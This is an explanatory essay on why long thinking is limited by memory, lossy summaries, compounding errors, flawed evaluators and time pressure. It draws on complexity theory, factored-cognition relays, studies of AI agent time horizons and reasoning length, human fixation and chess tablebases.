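A mind that has all the data it needs still has to store that data, along with every result it wants to use again. If its memory is fixed in size, it will eventually stop having new thoughts, however long it continues.

Suppose a machine has *S* bits of memory, follows fixed rules and receives nothing from outside. Its memory includes everything that affects what it does next, such as its place in a program. Each bit is 0 or 1, so the machine has at most 2^*S* possible states. If it runs for 2^*S* steps without halting, it passes through 2^*S* + 1 states, counting the first, so at least two of them are the same. Each state determines the next, so once a state recurs, the machine repeats the same sequence of states for ever.

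Every extra bit doubles the limit. The table shows how long a machine could last at 10^15 steps per second.

| Memory | Longest possible time before repeating | Typical time with randomly chosen rules |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 1.1 seconds | 42 billionths of a second |
| 100 bits | 40 million years | 1.4 seconds |
| 200 bits | 5 × 10^37 years | 50 million years |

A machine with *S* bits of memory runs longest without repeating a state if it visits all 2^*S* states, as a simple counter does. If each state instead leads to a randomly chosen one, the first repeat typically comes after about 1.25 × √(2^*S*) steps. The same reasoning explains why a group of only 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday.

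Even the shorter times in the table wouldn't hold back a realistic mind, since the Manchester computer of 1950 already had over 800 times as much memory as the largest machine listed. People and AI models do repeat themselves, but usually because they have run out of ideas or forgotten what they tried, not because they have run out of states. In practice, memory limits thinking more by restricting how much a mind can hold and relate at once.

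### Trading memory for time

A patient thinker can sometimes manage with very little memory. For example, to find out whether the first player can force a win in a game of at most 40 moves, they can work through every line of play in turn, remembering only the current line and the options already tried at each move. But with 35 options per move, the number of lines has 62 digits.

Computer scientists use two sets of problems to study the trade between time and memory. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains those it can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. Everything in P is also in PSPACE, because a machine needs at least one step to fill each cell of memory. Most experts believe, though nobody has proved, that PSPACE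 also contains problems outside P. If they are right, a thinker with modest memory could solve those problems only by working for an extremely long time.

Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that a Turing machine with several tapes can reproduce any computation of *t* steps using memory of order √(*t* log *t*). The previous best method, from 1975, needed about *t*/log *t*. For a computation of a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the new method reduces the memory needed from 25 billion cells to about six million. The computer scientist Mahdi Cheraghchi told Scientific American that many researchers had thought so little memory could not be enough.

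Williams divides the *t*-step computation into blocks of *b* steps. In each block the machine can change only about *b* cells of each tape, so about *b* symbols are enough to record the result. Each block depends on only a few earlier ones. These dependencies form a tree with the final block at the top, the blocks it needs below it, and so on for up to *t*/*b* levels. The obvious way to work through the tree saves no memory, because it stores a result of length *b* at every level, which takes *b* × *t*/*b* = *t* cells.

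James Cook and Ian Mertz had found a better way, which adds new results to memory that already holds other data and later subtracts them again. It needs only about

*b* + (*t*/*b*) log *b*

cells. The first term grows with *b* and the second shrinks, and they are about equal when *b* is of order √(*t* log *t*). Computational Complexity's *You Need Much Less Memory than Time* (2025) sums up the underlying difference: a computer can reuse memory, but it can't reuse time.

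The method saves memory but takes an enormous amount of time, because it computes the same blocks over and over. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026) gives a running time exponential in roughly √*t* for a variant of the method. For a trillion steps, 2^√*t* has about 300,000 digits. Williams's proof also doesn't cover every computer that can jump directly to any cell of its memory.

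Such repetition adds up quickly. Suppose a theory consists of 30 results, and the proof of each one after the second uses the two before it. A mathematician who writes down every result needs 30 proofs, while one who keeps no results and proves each again whenever it comes up needs about 1.7 million. Storing results can therefore help a long line of thought far more than extra speed.

### Seven items and a notebook

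People have very little working memory, which they use to hold and manipulate information. Wolfram estimates that it holds five to seven items. The host of the podcast The Jim Rutt Show put the figure for images at three or four. He thought a mind with room for 100 would be qualitatively beyond anything we have seen, because it could notice connections between so many ideas. His guest, the economist Robin Hanson, replied that people already extend their working memory with written records and recordings.

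Whether records can make up for limited memory depends on how many ideas a thinker has to relate at once. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs, and a person with a list could consider each pair for ten seconds and finish in about 14 hours. At the same pace, every group of three would take 11 working weeks, and every group of seven would take about 5,000 years without a break. A mind that could hold all 100 ideas at once would also need to search, but it could notice a pattern among seven of them without first picking out the right seven.

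People partly get round the limit by chunking, or learning to treat several items as one. Around 1980, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University trained a student who could at first repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. After more than 230 hours of practice over 20 months, he could repeat 79, largely by turning groups of digits into running times, which he knew well as a keen runner. But he could still repeat only about six letters, because he had stored useful patterns for digits in his long-term memory without enlarging his working memory. A lemma similarly lets a mathematician treat several steps of reasoning as one.

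Writing removes the limit on how much information a person can keep. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while another character, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers think that Otto, like Inga, already believed the museum was at that address, because he always carries the notebook, can consult it easily and trusts what it contains.

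An address is an easy case, because Otto can use it without understanding anything else. If he found a proof in the notebook that he could no longer follow, he would have the result and perhaps every step, but not the understanding that would help him prove something new. He might regain that understanding by working through the proof again, and good notes would make that quicker.

### Passing a problem on every ten minutes

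We can test how much of a line of thought notes can preserve by repeatedly replacing the person who reads them. In its work on factored cognition, the research organisation Ought (2018) studied whether people can answer difficult questions by dividing the thinking into small pieces for workers "who don't know the big picture". If they can, no single mind has to work on a problem from start to finish.

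In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe an experiment from the autumn of 2018 with 103 volunteer programmers. The first player received a mathematical programming problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the work took over, and so on until somebody found the answer. One of the simpler problems was counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

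Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay teams started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. In that time, a person working alone could have solved 32 problems at 90 minutes each.

The comparison is rough. The players had little practice at working this way, and they spread their time across many problems, so each problem got only 72 minutes on average and only 25 problems had more than five players. Goldhaber and Evans didn't give the same problems to people working alone under controlled conditions. They conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient on such problems.

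The longest chain failed even though its 41 players worked for nearly seven hours between them and made substantial progress. One line of the code contained a mistake that nobody found, probably because each player's ten minutes was too short to understand such a large program. Somebody who had written the whole program would at least have known what each part was for.

One participant recalled that they sometimes opened ten pages of notes with no clear next step and needed their full ten minutes to read them. They made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which they could do without understanding the whole problem. In these cases, the participant got instructions from the notes but not the understanding of whoever had divided up the work.

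Notes can also grow until nobody has time to use them. If every player adds text that takes 30 seconds to read, the twenty-first player spends the whole turn reading. Some players therefore spent their turns tidying the notes, as textbook writers do for science, and another reader suggested having one in every few players do only that.

Passing on an explanation does not always help, though. Goldhaber and Evans mention an experiment in which each participant gave the next one advice about using a tool. Participants improved without understanding why the tool worked, and theories from earlier participants could make later participants do worse, perhaps because they experimented less.

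Dividing a task into steps can still help a mind that couldn't do it all at once. EleutherAI tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on nested arithmetic. On the simplest problems, it got 66 per cent right when it worked step by step and 15 per cent when it answered directly. With three levels of nesting, it got 17 and 2 per cent right, since a mistake in any step could make the answer wrong.

### AI agents that live on summaries

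Modern AI agents regularly work in something like the relay. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When the record of an agent's work grows too long for its context, the agent continues from a summary, as the models in AISI's tests did.

Agents can work well from summaries of their history. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of tasks that required many successive actions, such as repairing software or helping a simulated customer. Some agents kept their full history, while others summarised it whenever it passed a threshold, which was as low as 6,000 tokens in some tests. Summarising changed the success rate by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points, depending on the tasks and the threshold.

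In the most extreme version, the agent took one action, updated its summary and discarded everything else.

| Model and tasks | Full history | New summary after every action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, software repairs | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, command-line tasks | 47.2% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, software repairs | 84.4% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, command-line tasks | 87.6% | 84.3% |

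These agents did far better than the relay players, but their tasks were easier to resume. Their files stayed on the computer, so an agent starting a new context could inspect the code it had written in an earlier one. Most of the tasks were also fairly short. The median full history was between 17,000 and 32,000 tokens, so we can infer little from the results about a project with hundreds of summaries.

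Other tasks are certain to suffer. In an example from Belcak and colleagues, an agent watches a long series of coin tosses and later has to report one of them. The counting argument about machine states applies here too. There are 2^*n* possible sequences of *n* tosses, and a summary of *S* bits can distinguish at most 2^*S* of them. If *n* is larger than *S*, at least two sequences must produce the same summary, and an agent that has only the summary can't tell which one occurred. *KVMem* (2026) applies this to summaries in general. A summary that discards information can't be guaranteed to keep what the agent will need unless the agent knows in advance what that is.

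Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, measured such losses. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of 2,000 invented facts about drugs, had it summarise them in about 3,000 characters, and asked about 20 of them. It answered 40 per cent correctly and declined the rest for lack of information. At 1.5 characters per fact, the summary was bound to lose a great deal. The exact figure is doubtful, because in a second comparison the same model answered none of the questions correctly after a much milder fivefold compression, while the best of the four models tested got 45 per cent.

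Summaries of summaries also lost instructions. Zahn and Chana scattered 20 unusual requirements through a long conversation about a software project, such as retrying a failed request seven times instead of the usual three. The model kept 91 per cent of them after one round of summarising, 62 per cent after two and 46 per cent after three. If each later round kept about 70 per cent of what remained, less than 5 per cent of the requirements would be left after ten rounds.

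The lost requirements were harder to notice than the lost facts. The model could detect that it had no answer when somebody asked about a missing fact, but nobody asked about the missing requirements, and it confidently went back to the defaults. People who return to an old project can make the same mistake if their notes record what they decided but not what they ruled out.

A summary can also make a guess look like a fact. According to *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), an agent that reads its summary can't tell a plan the model made up from something it observed. The paper surveys 29 sets of instructions for writing summaries and finds that most ask for decisions and next steps. The relay players found clear next steps very useful, so it would probably be better to label each entry as an observation, a decision or a guess than to leave next steps out.

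A larger context does not fully solve the problem. *Slipstream* (2026) cites studies in which accuracy fell by 13.9 to 85 per cent as the context grew, even though it still contained all the relevant information. Yet Zahn and Chana found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could look up single facts almost perfectly in a list that filled 97.5 per cent of its context. Finding one clearly labelled fact seems much easier than relating many facts to each other.

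Storing the full record outside the context and letting the agent search it prevents most of the losses. Belcak and colleagues suggest this for the coin tosses. When Zahn and Chana stored each drug fact as a separate database record, the model found every fact they asked about, even among 10,000. On questions that required combining several facts, the records raised accuracy from 31.6 to 78.9 per cent. An agent with a good searchable record can therefore recover almost any result, but it still has to know what to look for and combine the right results.

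### Do minds wear out as they learn?

Hanson thinks a mind that runs for centuries would face another limit even if it never forgot anything. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he expected ems, which are computer emulations of particular human brains, to become mentally inflexible as they accumulated experience. On the podcast he said that a typical em would run about 1,000 times faster than a human and have to retire after roughly a century of its own experience, or little more than a month of calendar time. In *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he put the limit at a few subjective centuries, after which copies made from new scans of young people would replace the old ems.

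The prediction rests on Hanson's general hypothesis, in Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Software Rot?*, that systems that adapt to one context tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He distinguishes a system's content, which is easy to change without disturbing the rest, from its architecture, which is not. As a system accumulates content that depends on its architecture, the architecture becomes harder to change, until starting again takes less work. He sees this pattern in software, firms, legal systems and product design, and in machine learning systems that struggle to learn a new subject after training on a different one.

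The computer scientist Daniel Lemire objected that some of the most useful software is old and heavily modified. Linux, first written for one kind of personal computer, now runs much of the internet and, through Android, many phones. Hanson answered that such systems last because their core architecture still suits the problem. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, since he could explain any long-lived system this way. His answer also leaves open whether the architecture of a human brain would suit centuries of varied thought.

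Evidence from human ageing is also mixed. Florida State University's *At What Age are Workers too Old?* reports that working memory, reasoning and mental speed decline from people's twenties onwards in studies that compare age groups, but less steeply in studies that follow the same people. Knowledge tends to increase. Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital found that some of the abilities needed for new problems don't peak until about 40. More importantly, human ageing can't show how much flexibility a mind loses just by learning, because old people have old brain cells as well as long experience, and an em would have only the experience.

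A person can resist new ideas without having a less flexible mind. A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that a scientist who has spent decades on one theory has reason enough to defend it, because a new theory would make much of their knowledge less valuable.

Hanson recognises one clear exception to his pattern. Species that can live in many environments have kept adapting for very long periods, even though every individual ages and dies. He suspects that keeping some part of their design flexible has continually required large evolutionary sacrifices.

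Replacing an old em with a fresh scan would similarly restore flexibility, but it would lose everything the old em understood and hadn't written down. The result would be a relay with turns of a century or more. Some players in the ten-minute relay spent their whole turn reading, but a new em that needed 25 years to learn a field would still have most of the century left to extend it.

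## Why can a longer line of thought end in a worse answer?

A mind that keeps all its earlier results also keeps its mistakes, and later steps may build on them. Suppose each step of an argument is right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the result. An argument of *n* steps is then right with probability *p*^*n*. If *p* is 99 per cent, an argument of 100 steps has a 37 per cent chance of being right, and one of 1,000 steps has a chance of about one in 23,000.

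Checking changes this. Suppose the thinker checks every step, catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, never rejects a right one, and redoes any step that fails. An attempt passes if it is right, or if it is wrong and the check misses it. The chance that an accepted step is wrong is therefore

(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)].

| Steps right at the first attempt | Mistakes caught | Chance that 100 steps are all right | Chance that 1,000 steps are all right |
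|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | none | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | none | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 36% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

Catching nine in ten mistakes helps about as much as making a tenth as many. It is often easier, because an outside check can be far more reliable than any thinker. The thinker in the last row makes ten times as many mistakes as the one in the first row, but needs only 11 per cent more attempts to get through 1,000 steps with a good chance of success. If nobody had checked the 17 million lines in the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and each line had had a one-in-a-million chance of being faulty, the chance of a sound proof would have been about one in 24 million.

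The timing of checks also matters. A thinker who gets 99 per cent of steps right, and has a perfect check after each one, needs about 1,010 attempts on average to complete 1,000 steps. If the same thinker can check only the final result, and has to start again whenever it is wrong, the average rises to about 23 million attempted steps.

All this assumes that the check misses mistakes at random. Someone with a false belief that makes a wrong step look right can check the step a hundred times and pass it every time.

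### The half-life of an AI agent

METR's data on AI agents seemed at first to fit the simplest version of this model. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Each agent then has a half-life, *h*, and succeeds at a task of length *t* with probability 2^(−*t*/*h*). An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

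Ord compared this curve with METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields. Judging by eye, he found that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable numbers instead of one. A constant failure rate also predicts that an agent's time horizon at 80 per cent success is 0.32 times its horizon at 50 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80 per cent horizon should have been 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that models' 80 per cent horizons are generally a quarter to a sixth of their 50 per cent horizons, a larger gap than a constant failure rate predicts.

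People fit the model less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate predicts a success rate of about 6 per cent at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20 per cent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data may mix people of different ability.

In February 2026 he gave up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, *k*, to the model:

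chance of success = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*).

If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every AI model, usually near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had longer horizons but much the same *k*. For an agent and a person who both complete half of all one-hour tasks, these figures imply:

| Length of task | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | AI agent (*k* = 0.6) | Person (*k* = 0.37) |
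|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success rate against task length can't show that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, because different tasks may have different failure rates. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of ten minutes and the other half ten hours. An agent would complete 47 per cent of one-hour tasks and 44 per cent of two-hour tasks. The curve flattens because the agent fails almost all the hard tasks within the first hour, although its failure rate on any given task never changes.

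Zhao also tested whether the same steps are equally hard in short and long tasks. Two open models were given chains of small calculations, each using the previous result. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when it had 48. For gpt-oss-20b, doubling the task from 48 to 96 steps lowered accuracy on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points. The longer tasks came with longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which seem to explain essentially all of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. Both models are small, and larger ones may do better.

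In a different set of controlled tasks, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) finds that a constant failure rate best describes the decline in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. In most of the others, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. So the half-life is a reasonable first guess for an unfamiliar task, but a poor basis for predicting success at ten times the longest length measured.

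### How small improvements lengthen tasks

If errors compound, so do improvements. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate the number of steps, *H*, that a model can complete with probability *s* if it gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects itself:

*H* = ln *s* ÷ ln *p*.

At 90 per cent accuracy per step, a task can be about 7 steps long and still have an even chance of success. At 99 per cent it can be 69 steps long, and at 99.9 per cent, 693. The improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent would barely show on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times as long.

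Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out a plan by giving them a list of words, each with a number attached, and asking them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task needs no ingenuity, and almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns.

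The models also got worse at individual steps as they went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the earlier answers in the record with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models did better with long records, but not with records full of errors. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue text in the way it has been going, and when a text already has many mistakes, more usually follow.

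Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In a single turn, at 80 per cent success, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, whereas large models that answered directly failed at about six or fewer. By the formula above, GPT-5 made about one mistake in every 9,800 steps. But many workers could share the job of adding up numbers, so the result is weaker evidence about problems whose steps depend on each other.

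### Reasoning past the right answer

More reasoning usually improves AI models' answers, but on some tasks it makes them worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, set out to build such tasks and tested nine models on them, including the leading ones of mid-2025. The simplest task says that somebody has an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as it reasoned for longer. With irrelevant computer code in place of the probabilities, it fell to about 80 per cent. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 per cent, while OpenAI's o3 was steadier.

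The figure for DeepSeek R1 comes from comparing its shorter answers to a question with its longer ones. A model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, so the extra length may not have caused the mistakes. The result for Claude Opus 4 is stronger evidence, because the model's accuracy also fell when the researchers asked it to think for longer.

Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73, but Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress when it reasoned for longer. Both are plausible influences on grades, and a longer search will find more such influences. The pattern was similar on logic puzzles. Models worked through the clues in order in their shortest solutions, but in their longest they often tried every possible arrangement and kept doubting correct deductions. Gema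 and colleagues found no such decline on ordinary arithmetic tests.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, looked for a decline on harder mathematics. They made two models with 32 billion parameters, small by current standards, use between 500 and 16,000 tokens on 60 competition problems. DeepSeek-R1-32B's score rose from 28.2 per cent to a peak of 55.8 per cent at 12,000 tokens, then fell to 54.9 per cent. The score of s1-32B fell 1.8 points after its peak. On a separate set of problems, the best amount of thinking was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest and 7,500 for the hardest.

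The late decline is weak evidence that longer thinking does harm, and the results support diminishing returns much better. With one fixed answer to each of 60 problems, accuracy can only change in steps of 1.7 points, so a fall of 0.9 points is less than one problem. The study's counts of changed answers are also impossible as described. It lists 79 changes from right to wrong after 12,000 tokens but only 31 after 1,000 tokens, although the second count should include all the changes in the first.

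A more direct test is to interrupt a model and make it answer at once. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) did this after every step of reasoning, mainly with open models that answer questions about images. If each model had stopped the first time it had the right answer, its accuracy would have been nearly 10 percentage points higher on average. Some of these early right answers must have been lucky, because a model that switches between four options will probably pass through the correct one. But models abandoned a right answer in 24 per cent of cases when they had no options to choose from, compared with 11 per cent when they did, so luck can't be the whole explanation.

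In *Limited Reasoning Space*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that every model has a maximum useful length of reasoning. They assume that each step multiplies the existing error by a factor *ρ* and adds some new noise. If *ρ* is above 1, errors grow exponentially, as in a weather forecast. With *ρ* at 1.1, cutting the variance of the noise to a tenth allows only about 12 more steps. In their experiments on difficult mathematics problems, the success rate fell below 10 per cent when the reasoning went much beyond 20 steps.

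But if the thinker corrects more than it distorts, *ρ* is below 1, so old errors fade and the limit disappears. Li and colleagues assume that *ρ* is usually above 1 for complex tasks. That may have been true of the models they tested, which had 7 to 72 billion parameters and mostly date from 2024. It can't be true of all models, since Claude Opus 4.7 worked on gotree for 14 hours and produced an almost perfect program.

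### What helps

Stopping earlier helps less than one might expect. Caldarella and colleagues found that common methods of stopping early cut the length of reasoning by up to half without reducing how often models abandoned right answers. The best time to stop is when the model first reaches the right answer, but only someone with the answer key can recognise that moment.

Several other remedies limit how much of its earlier reasoning a model can see. Sinha and colleagues reduced the effect of past mistakes by removing old answers from the record. In *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) made two very small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, keep only the question, their first thought and the shortest later one. They chose the shortest because models tend to write more when they are struggling. Accuracy then stayed steady as the models continued reasoning, but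 fell when they kept all their earlier thoughts.

Li and colleagues had models summarise their progress and discard the rest of their reasoning whenever their uncertainty built up. This seems to help, but it is unclear by how much. In one of their tables, it raises Llama-3-70B's score on a set of olympiad problems from 12.5 to 42.7 per cent. In another, the nearly identical Llama-3.1-70B starts at 76.8 per cent on the same set and rises to 83.4. The summaries can also leave out results that the model needs later.

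Better evidence and better training can help without discarding anything. In the grades task, showing Claude Opus 4 between 8 and 16 examples of real students with their grades largely stopped it from drifting towards sleep and stress as predictors. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that a model that answers questions about sound got worse with longer reasoning until its developers rewarded good reasoning in training as well as right answers. The model's best accuracy, 77.1 per cent, came with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about long thought.

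### Finding answers that fool the judge

A thinker who makes no mistakes in reasoning can still do worse with more time if the evaluator is faulty. Suppose a program generates answers at random and keeps the one with the highest score. Most answers are mediocre, and their score and true value are both 50. One in ten is good, and both numbers are 90. One in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring and gets 100, although it is worthless.

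| Answers generated | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 54 |
| 10 | 76 | 76 |
| 100 | 90 | 89 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 81 |
| 10,000 | 96 | 33 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0 |

The true value peaks at about 60 answers. After that, the search finds few better answers and more and more worthless ones that score well. Someone who saw only the scores would think the extra work was helping.

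Errors in scoring don't always do this much damage. If true quality and scoring errors both follow a bell curve with the same spread, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real, however long the search. The best-scoring of a million answers would then be about 3.4 standard deviations above average in true quality, compared with 4.9 with a perfect evaluator. More searching still helps, though less than it seems. The collapse in the table happens because the largest errors are much larger than the differences between honest answers.

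Taking a vote among many attempts has a similar weakness. If a model gives the right answer in 40 per cent of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 45 per cent, the most common answer among 1,001 attempts will be right only about 4 per cent of the time.

A person who works alone on a theory for years, and judges it by how convincing it seems, is searching for convincing arguments. More years will turn up more convincing ones, but they will be better only if the person is hard to fool. A proof checker such as Lean is much less likely than a person to accept a flawed proof.

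### Judging one's own thoughts

In early 2025, one sceptic argued against rapid AI progress mainly on the grounds that language models lack the ability to judge their own thoughts. On this view, one part of human intelligence produces thoughts and another deliberately assesses them. Language models have only the first, like a clever person who says whatever comes to mind. They can imitate the second by writing out their reasoning, checking the conclusion and trying again, but the imitation breaks down over long chains of reasoning. In one test, a DeepSeek model found the key idea of a small card puzzle several times and still submitted a wrong answer.

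The sceptic guessed that the best models could manage about four dependent steps, and expected them to gain perhaps one more every few months. The sceptic therefore thought human-level AI was unlikely within ten years, but allowed that reasoning in sequence might be a single trick, in which case models could go from four steps to 1,000 within two years.

Progress was much closer to the second possibility. Later in 2025, GPT-5 did its 2,176 additions. Those steps were easy and came with a plan, but in 2026 AI systems also solved the Navier–Stokes problem and, with Alpöge's guidance, proved the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody can do either in a handful of steps. The forecast of slow progress in sequential reasoning was wrong. The claim that good judgement limits long thought has held up better, because those successes were in mathematics, where a computer can check the reasoning. They don't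 test the sceptic's prediction that models would struggle most where feedback is scarce, as in philosophy.

People may also be worse at catching their own mistakes than the argument requires. It relies on the premise that a person could make progress on a problem indefinitely, because someone who thinks for a month will notice most of their wrong turns. One critic replied that extra rounds of reasoning do not remove a forecaster's biases. In a related failing that psychologists call fixation, an early idea keeps people from seeing a better one.

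In 1942, Abraham Luchins used puzzles about measuring water to show that a familiar method can keep people from seeing a simpler one. With jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, a person can get 100 by filling the second, then pouring out enough to fill the first once and the third twice. After several puzzles that could be solved this way, Luchins asked people to get 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3. Most used the same method, although they only needed to fill the first jar and pour off 3. In a later experiment by Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet, expert chess players who had found a familiar winning combination said they were looking for a quicker one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the first.

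More time in this state adds steps without adding ideas. A break may help for the same reason that clearing an AI model's record does.

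## When does a fast mind beat a slow one?

A mind that thinks for a century reaches the same answer as one that does the same thinking in an hour, provided the world stays the same in the meantime. But the world often changes, and then finishing early can matter more than finding the best answer.

### Where speed decides

The simplest case in which a fast mind beats a slow one is a deadline. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of birds near New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines, according to the NTSB's accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. CBS News reports that pilots in simulators repeatedly returned the aircraft to LaGuardia, but only by turning at once, with little or no time to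 work out what had happened. Calculations with a flight-planning program later put the limit for turning back at about 16 seconds after the bird strike. The program could calculate a landing path in under a second, but a mind that needed a minute would have found the path too late to use it.

An opponent who moves first can also make a correct answer worthless. If a share is on sale for £10.00 on one exchange while buyers on another will pay £10.01, the first trader to notice makes the profit and leaves none for the second.

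How much speed helps in a race depends on the problem. Suppose two minds are looking for the same discovery, every step gives either of them the same small chance of finding it, and one takes *s* steps for each step of the other. The faster one finds it first with probability *s*/(*s* + 1), so a mind twice as fast wins two races in three, and one ten times as fast wins ten in eleven. But if both have to work through the same fixed chain of steps, the faster mind always wins, even if it is only 1 per cent faster.

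Some things change faster than a slow mind can study them. In the 1910s, the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson took about six weeks to calculate by hand how the weather over part of Europe would change in six hours. He estimated that 64,000 people would have to work at once to calculate the whole world's weather as fast as it happened. A slow mind can still discover how storms form, because that stays the same from week to week, but it can't forecast tomorrow's storms in time.

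Finally, many quick trials can teach a thinker more than one long deliberation if each trial gives feedback. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it played 4.9 million games in about three days, with roughly 0.4 seconds of thought per move. At 200 moves a game, that is over 12 years of thinking time, so it must have played about 1,500 games at once. After 36 hours it was already better than AlphaGo Lee, the version that trained for several months and beat the champion Lee Sedol. A program that spent the same 12 years on a single game, at about three weeks per move, would have only one result to learn from. A slower mind could also play millions of games if it had enough time, but a rival that learned faster would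 be ahead of it the whole time.

### Answers worked out in advance

A slow thinker can win in real time by doing the work beforehand and storing the results, which is called precomputation. A clear example is the chess endgame tablebase, a file that gives the correct result for every position with only a few pieces.

Programmers build a tablebase backwards, starting with every position in which one side is checkmated. Any position from which a player can move into one of these is a win for that player. Any position in which every move leads to a win for the opponent is a loss. They repeat these two steps until no new wins or losses appear, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so programmers have to build the tables for those positions first.

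*7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, by revoof on the chess website Lichess, describes the largest complete set of tablebases. The set took five months to build on two machines, one of which could run 384 processes at once and had more than a terabyte of working memory. In one of its positions, White can force a winning capture, but Black can delay it until each side has made 517 moves. No human could work out those moves at the board, but a player with the table could look up each one.

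| Chess positions | Number | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| All with 7 pieces | 4.2 × 10^14 | 18.4 terabytes |
| Partial set with 8 pieces | 5.0 × 10^14 | 69 terabytes |
| All with 8 pieces | 3.8 × 10^16 | 1,500 to 2,000 terabytes (estimate) |
| All positions | about 10^43 | about 4 × 10^29 terabytes, at the 7-piece rate |

Adding an eighth piece multiplies the number of positions by about 90. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, Ronald de Man, who wrote the software and posts as syzygy, estimated in May 2026 that the largest of the 2,520 eight-piece tables would take about a month each. He thought the calculation was becoming feasible, but doubted that anyone would want to store the results. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Shannon rejected a "dictionary" of all chess positions as unfeasible. Even if each position took as little space as in the seven-piece tables, the 20-terabyte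 hard disks needed to store the dictionary would weigh about 2,500 times as much as the Earth.

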